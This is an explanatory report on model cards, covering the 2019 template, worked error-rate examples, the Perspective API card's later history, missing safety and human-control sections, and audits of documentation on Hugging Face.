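# Model cards: what they report, how they are used, and proposals to add safety sections

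## What a model card is, and the 2019 proposal

A model card is a structured document that describes a trained machine-learning model's purpose, test results, limits and risks. The model's developer usually writes the card and publishes it with the model.

Eight researchers at Google and one at the University of Toronto introduced the name and format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018). They proposed that anyone who releases a trained model should release a one- or two-page record with it. They posted the paper in 2018 and presented it at a conference in January 2019, so later writers mostly cite it as a 2019 paper.

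*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) lists seven kinds of reader. Machine-learning practitioners would use a card to check whether a model suits their task, model developers to compare it with rival models, and software developers to design products around its weak points. The list also includes policymakers, organisations considering adopting a model, people who know enough machine learning to combine or adjust models, and people affected by a model's outputs, who might use the card to pursue a remedy. Nobody has really settled which of these readers should come first in a two-page card. Views also differed in the comments on AI accountability received by a US agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). According to NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), Hugging Face (a company that hosts models for download) focused on prospective users, the Association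 for Computing Machinery wanted documents for experts and trained members of the community, and the US Chamber of Commerce wanted cards that an average person could understand.

### Models, systems and evaluations

A model, here, is a function produced by training. It has many numerical parameters and turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a score for "smiling". A system is what people use, and it contains one or more models plus other components, such as filters and a user interface. Under Recital 97 of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a model likewise needs further components before it counts as a system.

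*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a speech-to-speech translation service, which may chain together separate models for recognising speech, translating text and synthesising a voice. It also points out that a system made of safe components can be unsafe, and that engineers can sometimes build a safe system from unsafe components. A card about one model therefore leaves out much about the product. The distinction between models and systems also matters legally, because rules such as the AI Act aim to put different duties on the providers of each. However, the distinction is not clear-cut. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a review of existing definitions, argues that the older vocabulary fits poorly with large language models, which are not obviously models *of* anything.

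An evaluation is a test of a model. In the simplest kind, the developer runs the model on inputs with known correct answers, compares its outputs with those answers, and summarises the results in one or more numbers, often an average over the whole test set. In a disaggregated evaluation, the developer reports results separately for each group of people or each condition. This kind of evaluation is central to the 2019 proposal.

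Three properties most directly affect whether a model causes harm. Robustness is how well the model maintains its performance when inputs differ from its training data or when someone designs inputs to make it fail. A limitation is a known condition or task where the model performs badly or should not be used. Controllability is how reliably people can direct, correct, restrict or stop a system, and much of it depends on the software and staff around the model.

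### Related documents

Researchers proposed several other kinds of documentation at about the same time. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) lists questions for a dataset's creators about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what uses suit it, and who will distribute and maintain it. Arnold and colleagues at IBM proposed the FactSheet, which covers a whole AI service. It is modeled on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer vouches for tests of its own product. The system card described in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues at Meta, 2022) gives an overview of a system's components, how they interact and how the system uses data.

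In practice, companies often treat "model card" and "system card" as interchangeable. NTIA found that developers often cite Mitchell and colleagues as their template but disclose very different amounts. Meta's card for its language model LLaMA broke the training data down by source, with percentages. For the successor, Llama 2, Meta said little more than that it had used a "new mix" of publicly available data.

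### The case for cards

Mitchell and colleagues started from several failures that people discovered only after companies had put models into use. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face. She and others then measured how well such systems worked on different groups. As Gebru and colleagues summarise one result, three commercial gender classifiers were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but had error rates as high as 33 percent on darker-skinned women. A buyer who saw only the average accuracy would not have known about this difference.

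The remedy has precedents outside computing. Crash tests did not use dummies with typical female proportions until researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began requiring drug companies to break down trial results by age, race and gender.

Breaking results down by one characteristic at a time may still not be enough. Mitchell and colleagues retell the case of Emma DeGraffenreid, one of the plaintiffs who sued General Motors over its treatment of Black women and lost in 1976. The judges reasoned that the company could not be discriminating because it hired many women, as secretaries, and many Black people, in its factories. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men, so the company had almost no Black women in these jobs even though its figures for women and for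 Black people each looked fine. The proposal therefore calls for *intersectional* results, which cover two or more characteristics at once (such as results for older men, not just for men and for older people).

### The nine sections

The template opens with a Model Details section, which lists who built the model and when, its version and how it differs from earlier ones, its type, how the developer trained it, its licence, and an address for questions. The version entry lets readers tie a known bug to the right release. Mitchell and colleagues add that a company need not disclose proprietary techniques in this section.

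The Intended Use section comes next and lists the primary uses, the primary users and the out-of-scope uses. Warning labels on food and toys inspired the out-of-scope entry. One of the paper's sample entries reads "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", where a token is a word or part of a word.

The third section, Factors, lists what might make performance vary. Mitchell and colleagues sort factors into groups (usually of people), instrumentation (the equipment that captured the input, such as a camera and its lens) and environments (lighting, for example). The developer records both the factors that could plausibly matter and the factors on which the evaluation reports. A reader can compare the two entries to see which plausible sources of failure nobody has tested.

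The developer names the performance measures in the Metrics section and explains why they were chosen. If the model produces a score and someone has to pick a cut-off above which the answer counts as "yes", the developer also gives the cut-off and the reason for it. A digital card would ideally have a slider that lets readers see the effect of other cut-offs. The section also covers uncertainty, for example with confidence intervals. Uncertainty matters more than usual in a disaggregated evaluation because each slice of the test set is smaller than the whole.

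Evaluation Data covers which datasets the developer tested on, why the developer chose them, and how it prepared them. Mitchell and colleagues want at least some of these datasets to be public, so that outsiders can repeat the test, and they want hard cases included. For example, they say that a model for a workplace with fairly similar staff should be tested on a population like that one, and then on a second set with people who may be harder for the model, such as children and the elderly.

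The Training Data section should ideally be as detailed as the Evaluation Data section. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" says that ownership or confidentiality will often prevent this, and requires at least basic information on how the various groups are distributed in the data.

The results themselves go under Quantitative Analyses, first for each factor alone and then for combinations of factors, with error bars.

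The Ethical Considerations section has five prompts. Does the model use sensitive data? Does it inform decisions about matters central to human life, such as health or safety, or could someone use it that way? What did the developer do to reduce risk? What harms may result from its use, who would be affected, and how likely and how large are the harms? Are any known uses especially fraught? Developers who cannot determine the harms should say so, so that readers can tell an unknown risk from one that nobody considered. The ninth section, Caveats and Recommendations, covers any remaining issues, such as groups missing from the test data, further tests that the results suggest, and advice on use.

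None of this is compulsory. Mitchell and colleagues describe the sections as neither complete nor exhaustive and expect developers to adapt them. (How often developers fill them in is a separate matter, which researchers have since measured on Hugging Face.)

### Four error rates

For a model that sorts cases into "yes" and "no", Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the card list four error rates. All four are calculated from the same four counts, known as the confusion matrix: true positives (TP), false positives (FP), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN). The following example uses invented numbers to show how the rates differ.

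Suppose a model screens people for an illness and flags those it classifies as ill. A hospital tests it on 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B, and 200 people in each group have the illness.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged (TP) | 180 | 120 |
| Ill and missed (FN) | 20 | 80 |
| Healthy and flagged (FP) | 80 | 20 |
| Healthy and cleared (TN) | 720 | 780 |
| Accuracy: (TP + TN) / everyone | 900/1,000 = 90% | 900/1,000 = 90% |
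| False positive rate: FP / (FP + TN) | 80/800 = 10% | 20/800 = 2.5% |
| False negative rate: FN / (FN + TP) | 20/200 = 10% | 80/200 = 40% |
| False discovery rate: FP / (FP + TP) | 80/260 = 30.8% | 20/140 = 14.3% |
| False omission rate: FN / (FN + TN) | 20/740 = 2.7% | 80/860 = 9.3% |

The model is right nine times in ten for both groups, but it misses one ill person in ten in group A and four in ten in group B. Pooling the groups gives a false negative rate of 25 percent, which matches neither group's rate. A doctor who saw only the flagged patients would conclude that the tool works better on group B, where one flag in seven is false, compared with nearly one in three in group A.

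The false positive and false negative rates give the chance of an error for a person whose true condition is known, while the false discovery and false omission rates give the chance of an error once the model has made its prediction. The second pair therefore also depends on how common the condition is. If only 100 of the 1,000 people in group A were ill, and the model kept its 10 percent false positive and false negative rates, it would flag 90 ill people and 90 healthy ones, and the false discovery rate would rise from 30.8 to 50 percent.

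Which error rate matters most depends on a person's relation to the system. In Mitchell and colleagues' example of a surveillance system, the people running it may care most about a low false negative rate, so that it misses nobody it should flag, while the people under surveillance may prefer a low false positive rate. Some comparisons of error rates across groups also correspond to formal definitions of fairness. Equal false negative rates satisfy a criterion called Equality of Opportunity, and equal false negative and false positive rates satisfy the stricter Equality of Odds. The invented screening model meets neither criterion, even though it is 90 percent accurate for every group.

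### The smile detector

The paper includes two finished cards. One is for a neural network that detects whether the person in a photograph is smiling. The developers trained and tested it on separate parts of CelebA, a public dataset of celebrity photographs. They meant it for light uses, such as drawing cartoon smiles on pictures or finding the smiling photos in a collection, and for describing images to blind people. Emotion detection is out of scope because the people who labelled the photographs judged how a face looked, not what the person felt.

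In the Factors section, the developers list gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity as potentially relevant. They tested only gender and age, which outside annotators had judged from the pictures.

At a cut-off of 0.5, all four overall error rates lie between 0.04 and 0.14. The false discovery rate is much higher for older men than for other groups, so a large share of the older men the model marks as smiling are not smiling. Men as a whole have a higher false negative rate, so the model misses more of their real smiles.

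Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the model may be a poor choice for a diverse audience, and that it fits best where detecting a smile matters more than detecting its absence, as in an application that picks out "fun moments". That seems reasonable for the false discoveries, since including an unsmiling photograph does little harm. It seems less suitable given the missed smiles, because the application would leave out more of the men's fun moments. They also suggest further training on pictures of older men. Before doing that, a developer would want the raw counts because, as in the screening example, a high false discovery rate can mean either that the model classifies older men's faces poorly or just that older men smile less often in these photographs.

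### The toxicity classifier

The other card is for the model behind Perspective API, which was already widely used. Perspective API was a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Other programs could send it a comment and get back a score between 0 and 1 for how likely readers were to find the comment toxic. Jigsaw meant it to support human moderators and give feedback to people writing comments. Fully automated moderation and judgements about specific individuals were out of scope.

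The test set consists of synthetic sentences, made by inserting identity terms such as "gay", "lesbian", "white" and "elderly" into templates, so that each term appears in the same toxic and non-toxic sentences. In real comments, some groups receive a disproportionate share of abuse, and a model trained on such comments can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of toxicity. For example, early versions of Perspective gave high toxicity scores to "I am a gay man".

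The measure on this card is pinned AUC. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. An AUC of 1.0 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. To "pin" the AUC to a term, the tester makes a test set in which half the comments contain the term and half are a random sample from the full set, then calculates the AUC on that set. If harmless comments with the word "gay" score as high as insults elsewhere in the set, the pinned AUC for "gay" drops.

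Mitchell and colleagues compared two versions of the classifier. Version 1 did badly on several terms, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". Version 5, after Jigsaw had worked on the problem, performed much more evenly across the terms. They show these results in charts. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) gives figures for versions 1 and 6 on a closely related test set. Pinned AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.96 for "gay", from 0.85 to 0.98 for "homosexual" and from 0.91 to 0.99 for "lesbian". For "heterosexual", it was already 0.98 in version 1.

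Borkan and colleagues, all of them at Jigsaw, were really writing to warn people off the metric. (One of them, Lucy Vasserman, was also an author of the model card paper.) A pinned AUC is a weighted average of four ordinary AUCs, which compare:

- non-toxic with toxic comments in the background sample
- non-toxic with toxic comments that contain the term
- non-toxic background comments with toxic comments that contain the term
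- non-toxic comments that contain the term with toxic background comments

The weights depend on how many comments of each kind are in the mixture. The bias against "gay" shows up mainly in the last comparison, so it gets less weight when the test set has fewer non-toxic comments with that word. To demonstrate this, Borkan and colleagues randomly deleted half of the non-toxic test comments containing "gay", which reduced the total with that word from 1,514 to 1,136. The pinned AUC of version 1 rose from 0.87 to 0.91, making the model look less biased even though it hadn't changed.

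The problem doesn't affect the example card because its synthetic test set is balanced, but real comments almost never are. A developer who applied the card's metric to real data could easily have published a reassuring number that meant very little.

Perspective's later history is a fair test of how long a model card stays accurate. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service. It credits Jigsaw for publishing model cards and its own bias tests, which few commercial providers do. But Jigsaw retrained the model without providing a changelog or letting users stay on a fixed version. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number rated toxic fell by 49 percent. A ranking of 37 language models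 that relied on such scores also changed. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of any input, which Jigsaw's published documentation did not mention.

The 2019 template was adequate here, since it has a place for both facts, but the card was not kept up to date. The Model Details section has an entry for the version and what has changed in it, and Mitchell and colleagues gave a limit on text length as an example of an out-of-scope use. They had also written, about this same classifier, that a developer needs to update the card with each release.

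Perspective's high scores on template sentences did not carry over to everything else either. Hartmann and colleagues collect later findings that it over-flagged African-American English, and that it gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 but the same insult in English 0.97. They also caution, seemingly with good reason, that Perspective's faults are so well known partly because Jigsaw published so much, and that nobody can say whether its closed competitors were any better. The record will not get much longer, since Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

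Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of whoever makes it. They thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardise cards enough to prevent misleading results, deliberate or not. They wanted cards used alongside other checks, including third-party audits.

### Safety in the template

Ethical Considerations has separate prompts for risks, harms and mitigations, and the caveats section covers remaining concerns. Factors and Evaluation Data cover test conditions. A developer who completes those sections carefully will report how a face model performs in poor light or with a cheap lens, which is a report on robustness to ordinary variation, though not under that name.

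No section covers inputs designed to make the model fail. Mitchell and colleagues mention adversarial testing only in their closing discussion, as another transparency tool that could be used alongside model cards. They use the word "robust" in passing, for instance when they say that knowing a model's intended users gives some insight into how robust it may be to different kinds of input.

Arnold and colleagues had already posted the first version of their FactSheets proposal when the model card paper came out. Their sample questions include how well the service is expected to perform on data with a different distribution and whether anyone had checked its robustness against adversarial attacks. Mitchell and colleagues were probably concerned with a different problem, errors that fall on some groups more than others. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues,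 2023) describes the 2019 work as focused primarily on ethics and fairness. It adapts model cards to the EU's draft AI Act, which has one article on human oversight and another on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. To do this, it revises the model card and adds two new cards, one for the use case and one for the system in operation.

The template's lack of a dedicated safety section hardly matters for a smile detector. The Ethical Considerations entry on that model's card says only that the faces belong to public figures and that the developers inferred nothing new about them, and little more seems necessary. The omission matters more for a general-purpose model that can write software or answer medical questions. *EvalCards* (2025), a later proposal for reporting test results, criticises the template for lacking a dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments, which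 it considers central for such models. Google has moved in that direction. The outline in its *Explore a model card* has four headings, and the one on evaluation includes safety tests and red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model behave harmfully. The outline has no heading for results by group.

The 2019 template covers human control even less than it covers robustness. It has no prompt about whether an operator can override, restrict or stop the model. Of the two example cards, the one for Perspective comes closest, because it rules out fully automated moderation. That implies a human moderator, but the card includes nothing about how the moderator would notice a bad score or what they could do about it.

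## Cards on Hugging Face: what developers write and whether it changes use

Hugging Face is the obvious place to study how developers use model cards, because its cards are public and a program can collect thousands of them. The platform encourages developers to write a card but doesn't require one.

### How the platform hosts a card

A developer shares a model on Hugging Face by uploading a folder of files, called a repository. The card is a text file in that folder named README.md, which the platform displays as the model's front page. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the file starts with a block of metadata in YAML, a plain format of labels and values. The rest is prose in Markdown, which marks headings and links with ordinary punctuation.

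The platform's software relies on the metadata. Hugging Face's *Building a model card* gives the example of CamemBERT, whose header lists the language as French, the licence as MIT and the training dataset as OSCAR. A user who filters the catalogue for French models will find it. The metadata entry most closely related to safety is a "not for all audiences" tag, which makes visitors click through a message before they can read the card. Developers describe limitations and misuse in the prose, if at all. Hugging Face tells developers that they can publish a model without a card, and that a card need not include every section.

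Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* has headings that include uses, training, evaluation, environmental impact, and "Bias, Risks, and Limitations". Hugging Face defines a bias as a stereotype or uneven performance across groups, a risk as a social problem that the model might cause, and a limitation as a likely failure that users can address by following the card's recommendations. The definition of a limitation is odd, since the failures a reader most needs to know about may be the ones with no remedy. Neither robustness nor human control has a heading. The template has an optional place for tests of social harm, with sample questions such as whether the model is safe for children. Hugging Face also recommends disaggregated evaluation, but notes that developers mostly use the evaluation section for overall benchmark scores.

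Hugging Face expects three kinds of people to contribute to a full card: a developer, a project organiser and a "sociotechnic", meaning someone such as a lawyer or ethicist who can analyse how technology and society interact. Few projects have such a team. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI in the OSS*, examined 456,545 ready-to-use models on the platform in June 2024 and found that individuals had contributed 87.6 percent of them. Someone working alone has to fill all three roles. In a user study by Hugging Face, writers found the section on bias, risks and limitations the hardest.

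### What developers wrote in 2022

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the usual baseline. It covers every model repository on Hugging Face as of October 1, 2022. Of the 74,970 repositories, 32,111 (42.8 percent) had a card, and those models drew 90.5 percent of all downloads. The paper also gives the share with cards as 44.2 percent in one place, which doesn't match its counts.

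The download figure does not show that cards attract users. Popular models often come from research groups, which have papers to cite and reputations to protect, and these models might well have been popular without a card.

To find out what the cards covered, Liang and colleagues wrote a program that sorted sections by keywords in their titles and text. It classified a section that mentioned CO2, for example, as environmental impact. The program labeled 89.5 percent of sections. The authors treat this as evidence that the method is reliable, but the figure doesn't show how many of the labels were correct.

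| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

These fill rates cover only models that have a card. The 17.4 percent of cards with a limitations section amount to about 5,600 cards, or 7.5 percent of all models on the platform. After adjusting for model type, Liang and colleagues estimate that the share of cards with a limitations section was falling by about 0.3 percentage points a week, while the share with a training section was rising by 0.2 points.

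A fill rate can overstate how many developers considered a topic, because software sometimes writes the section. Of the 639 environmental sections, 542 had the standard wording of AutoNLP or AutoTrain, two tools that build a model for the user and write part of the card. The developers who used these tools may never have thought about emissions.

Liang and colleagues also used a program that groups similar sentences to study what the limitations sections contained. Of these sections, 30.1 percent discussed the data, as when a developer warned that a model trained mostly on biomedical text might do worse on other subjects. The model itself was discussed in 27.2 percent. One summarising model ignored anything after the first 1,024 tokens, and another might have inherited biases from BERT, the older language model it was built on. Disclaimers appeared in 11.6 percent, such as a statement that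 nobody should treat the model as a clinical diagnostic tool. The three shares add up to 68.9 percent, so at least 31 percent of the sections had none of these themes, or had them in a form that the program missed.

The 100 most-downloaded models were more likely than others to have a limitations section. Of those sections, 89.2 percent had a disclaimer, and just over half discussed data or model limitations. A reader who knows about the 1,024-token limit can split a long document into pieces, but a disclaimer that third parties are responsible for mitigating the model's risks doesn't tell the reader what to look out for.

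The evaluation sections also gave little detail. The sentence-grouping program found results in only 26.9 percent of them, or about 4 percent of all cards. Developers who gave scores tended to report one figure for the whole test set, a practice that Mitchell and colleagues had proposed model cards to replace.

### Adding cards to 42 models

Liang and colleagues then tested whether a better card changes how much people use a model. They chose 42 models that ranked among the 5,000 most-downloaded, dated from 2021 or 2022, and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. A co-author who worked at Hugging Face wrote a detailed card for each, averaging about 600 words and taking about 40 minutes per card. The team uploaded 26 of the cards in the week of November 7, 2022, and the other 16 a week later. For comparison, they randomly picked 92 models that met the same conditions and left their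 cards unchanged.

The outcome was average weekly downloads in the three weeks before the upload and the three weeks after. A plain before-and-after comparison would mix up the effect of the cards with everything else that happened that November. Liang and colleagues therefore used a difference-in-differences analysis, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group that got cards:

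Y = β₀ + β₁ · Treated + β₂ · After + β₃ · Treated · After

Y is a model's weekly downloads divided by its average weekly downloads before the upload, so that a few very popular models can't dominate the result. "Treated" is 1 for a model that got a new card and 0 for a comparison model. "After" is 1 for weeks after the upload and 0 for weeks before it.

The four coefficients follow from this coding. β₀ is the comparison group's average before the upload, and β₁ is the gap between the two groups at that time. Because of the division, both groups start at an average of 1, so β₀ is 1 and β₁ is 0. β₂ is the change in the comparison group, which stands in for what would have happened anyway. β₃ is the extra change in the models that got cards, and so the estimated effect of the cards. For the batch of 26 models, the numbers are:

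| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison models | β₀ = 1 | β₀ + β₂ = 1.024 |
| Models given cards | β₀ + β₁ = 1 | β₀ + β₁ + β₂ + β₃ = 1.022 |

Downloads rose by 2.2 percent for the models with new cards (95 percent confidence interval −1.5 to 5.9) and by 2.4 percent for the others (β₂ = 0.024), so the cards had no visible effect (β₃ = −0.002).

In the batch of 16, by contrast, downloads of the models with new cards rose by 29.0 percent (95 percent interval 10.6 to 47.5), while the comparison group showed no significant change. If the cards had no effect, a difference between the groups at least this large would occur about one time in a hundred (p = 0.01).

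Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the batch of 26, since people download fewer models over a holiday whatever the card is like. This explanation is weak because Thanksgiving fell on November 24 that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the same holiday applied to the comparison models.

Liang and colleagues also mention the small sample, which seems a better explanation. In a batch of 16, a single model whose downloads happened to double would raise the average by about 6 percentage points. The method also assumes that downloads in the two groups would have followed the same trend without the new cards, and three weeks of earlier data is not much to judge that by. Weighting the batches by size gives an average rise of about 12 percent over the 42 models, but the two batches' results disagree. Liang and colleagues ask for larger, randomised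 studies. They call the effect moderate, though "unproven" would be fairer.

Even a solid effect on downloads would be weak evidence about safety. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the platform counts every request for certain files, by default a settings file such as config.json, including requests that only ask for information about the file without fetching it. The standard figures don't merge repeat downloads by the same user, and people can download a model without opening its card. An automated test that reloads a model every hour can add 24 downloads a day, while a company that downloads the model once and builds it into a product with a million users may add one.

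A good card should also discourage some downloads, such as by telling a hospital that a model is unsuitable for diagnosis. A 29 percent rise in downloads could mean that readers understood the models better, that the pages looked more professional, or that any metadata added with the cards made the models easier to find. To measure whether cards make use safer, researchers would have to observe how people use the cards, for example whether they pick the right model for a task or notice that their planned use is out of scope.

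### Later audits

Researchers have since audited Hugging Face several more times. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked at the 500 most-downloaded models as of January 11, 2026. In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) had people read the cards of 500 sentiment-analysis models, which classify text as positive, negative or neutral. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran a tool over every model with more than 100 downloads. These audits and the June 2024 data from Chakraborti and colleagues give very different figures for how many developers write about safety.

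| Audit | Models | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 with cards, October 2022 | A limitations section | 17.4% |
| Chakraborti and colleagues | 456,545 ready to use, June 2024 | Text on risks, biases or limitations, excluding placeholders | 2.2% |
| Kadasi and colleagues | 500 sentiment models, August 2024 | Any information on bias, risks and limitations | About 4% |
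| Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded, January 2026 | "Safety-specific fields" | 75.2% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 with over 100 downloads, 2026 | An entry for technical limitations | 16.7% |

The audit by Chae and colleagues is the best guide to the models people download most today. Of the 500 models, 498 (99.6 percent) had a card and 85.0 percent had an explicit licence, but only 21.2 percent had an acceptable use policy, which lists things users must not do with the model. Alibaba has a usage policy for its popular Qwen models, but neither the cards nor the licences refer to it.

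The 75.2 percent figure for "safety-specific fields" needs careful interpretation because it appears to come from a keyword search rather than a count of entries on a form. Chae and colleagues searched the cards for words in twelve categories of risk, based on guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many of the words are ordinary. "Capabilities" counts towards both information security and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the two categories with the most matches (288 and 256 models). A card that mentions a model's "coding capabilities" therefore matches both. "Environment" counts as environmental impact, even in instructions for setting up a Python environment. "Synthetic" counts as obscene or abusive content. Another search word, "bias", is also the name of a kind of parameter in a neural network.

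The list also omits "limitation", "robust", "jailbreak", "red team" and even "safety". A developer's careful description of how a model fails on long documents or in poor light could therefore go uncounted.

A better list would fix some of this but still couldn't measure quality. Imagine one card with the sentence "We did not test for hate speech" and another with "The model produced hate speech in 3 of 2,000 tests". Both contain the same keyword, and only the second gives a reader a test result. Chae and colleagues make a similar complaint about the cards themselves. They found that safety sections often relied on broad warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing the tests, the failures or the conditions under which the safeguards gave way. (Their response was to design a safety card of their own, which a later section covers.)

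For the same reasons, the 17.4 percent from 2022 and the 75.2 percent from 2026 are not evidence of progress. Liang and colleagues looked for a section about limitations, while Chae and colleagues probably counted a card even if it had only one stray word on the subject. The 2022 figure also covers every card on the platform, including those of little-used models, and the 2026 figure covers only the 500 most-downloaded models. The nearest match in the 2022 data is the 39 percent of the top 100 that had a limitations section, but that is still a different measure. To find out whether cards have improved, someone would have to run one method on both sets of cards.

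### Do popular models have better cards?

Chae and colleagues found that how often people downloaded a model accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in how many safety keywords its card contained. The developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google tended to have many of the keywords and those for Qwen had few, which suggests that each company has a house style.

Kadasi and colleagues got a seemingly opposite result. Four annotators checked each of their 500 cards against the 39 entries in Hugging Face's template and recorded whether the information was there in full, in part or not at all. Models with fuller cards tended to rank higher in downloads, with a rank correlation of 0.62, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings.

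Both findings can be right. The top 100 of the sentiment models accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the downloads in their category, so the other 400 were close to unused. That sample therefore ranges from well-known models to abandoned experiments, and it makes sense that the experiments had poor cards. Chae and colleagues studied only hugely popular models. Among those, a difference of a few million downloads may have nothing to do with the card. The measures differ too, since an annotator checking for 39 kinds of information will find things that a search for risk words won't. Kadasi and colleagues add that causation could run in either direction, because people may prefer well-documented models, or the maintainers of a popular model may put more work into its card.

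Their annotators found nothing on bias, risks and limitations in about 96 percent of the cards, and nothing on out-of-scope uses in 99 percent. The type of model probably matters a great deal, since *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports out-of-scope uses in roughly 60 percent of a more varied set of 100 cards. For 23 percent of the sentiment models, the annotators couldn't even tell which output meant "positive" and which meant "negative", because the model returned labels such as "Label0" that the developer had not explained.

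Kadasi and colleagues also checked developers' reported scores by running the models on three public datasets. About 88 percent of the models with a reported score did worse than that score. They describe this as developers overstating performance, which goes further than the evidence. Almost none of the developers had named their test data, so the study compares scores from different datasets, and one would expect a model to score lower on unfamiliar text.

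The drop is still useful as a measure of robustness. The models' average F1 score (which combines false alarms and misses, with 1 as perfect) was 0.41 on 1,000 Reddit comments the team collected, compared with 0.74 on the cards. Part of that gap may come from the test, since the human annotators often disagreed about a comment's sentiment. But a developer who chose one of these models by its reported score would probably have been disappointed, and few of the cards included a warning about this.

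### Placeholders and automatic cards

Chakraborti and colleagues report the lowest figure for risk documentation, 2.2 percent, partly because they excluded text with no content. Some software libraries create a card from the template and put "More information needed" under each heading, and a program that looks only for headings or keywords may count such a card as complete. Chakraborti and colleagues note that even among models with cards, their rate is much lower than the one Liang and colleagues found. Placeholders may not explain the whole gap, since the platform grew about ninefold between the two studies and its mix of models changed.

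They also found that, among 7,092 models with enough public information to analyse, the odds that a card covered risks were about two and a half times as high if it also reported an evaluation. The analysis adjusted for factors such as team size and project age. This result is consistent with the idea that developers learn what is wrong with a model by testing it.

The pattern was less encouraging among 789 models that had competed on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models by their scores on six tests. Each standard deviation of extra accuracy was associated with 53 percent lower odds of documenting risks. Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that competition for rank draws attention away from everything else. Their explanation is plausible, but the result depends on the roughly 70 models (8.7 percent) that had any risk documentation.

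Erfan and colleagues started from the largest collection, nearly 3 million model records, and kept the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. For each model, they used an existing tool to generate an "AI bill of materials", a machine-readable list of the model's components and origins. The tool filled in the description field for 99.99 percent of the models, but only 211 of those descriptions (0.22 percent) contained anything beyond placeholder text.

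The tool found an entry for technical limitations for 16.7 percent of the models and a safety-risk assessment for 9.8 percent. Both were more common where the developer had also linked a paper and named a dataset. Of those models, 49 percent had an entry for limitations, compared with 7 percent of models with neither. The tool found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models. That can't be right, since Hugging Face's template has a section on uses and Liang and colleagues found many cards that described them. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may affect which fields appear. The 16.7 percent may therefore be too low, and it is probably a coincidence that it is close to the 17.4 percent from 2022.

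Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* now offers developers a tool that lets a coding agent, an AI program that can write and run code, handle the upload, the card and the metadata. More sections may well be filled in as a result, because an agent can write a paragraph under every heading in seconds. It can copy the training settings accurately from the files in the repository, but it has nothing to copy for the limitations section unless somebody has tested the model. If it guesses, auditors doing the next audit will find the fluent text much harder to screen out than "More information needed".

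## Studies of the people who write and read cards

A few researchers have studied why developers leave so many sections of model cards empty and how readers interpret the filled ones. Counting filled sections can't explain either, so they watched people write cards or asked them to use one.

### Prompting developers as they work

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, first searched for existing model cards. They searched Google for "model card", alone and with the names of firms such as Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon, checked the top results by hand, and found only 28 cards from companies. On GitHub they found 24, only one of which used Google's Model Card Toolkit, which fills in a card from stored metadata (*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, 2026). Bhat and colleagues suspect that few developers adopted the toolkit because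 it helps with statistics but offers little for the sections on intentions and concerns.

The researchers added 50 popular Hugging Face cards and 30 GitHub pages that didn't mention model cards, then checked all 132 documents against 22 yes-or-no questions. Only 32 percent of the documents covered when not to use the model. While 35 percent included some discussion of bias or ethics, fewer than 10 percent gave a measurement to support it. The Hugging Face cards contained about as much information as those GitHub pages, so Hugging Face's use of the name "model card" seems to have had little effect on what developers wrote.

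The best cards were specific. Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, which finds people, bags and faces in images, warned of trouble with objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels and with photographs taken in the dark. The ethics section of a Salesforce card, by contrast, said only that the company had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data.

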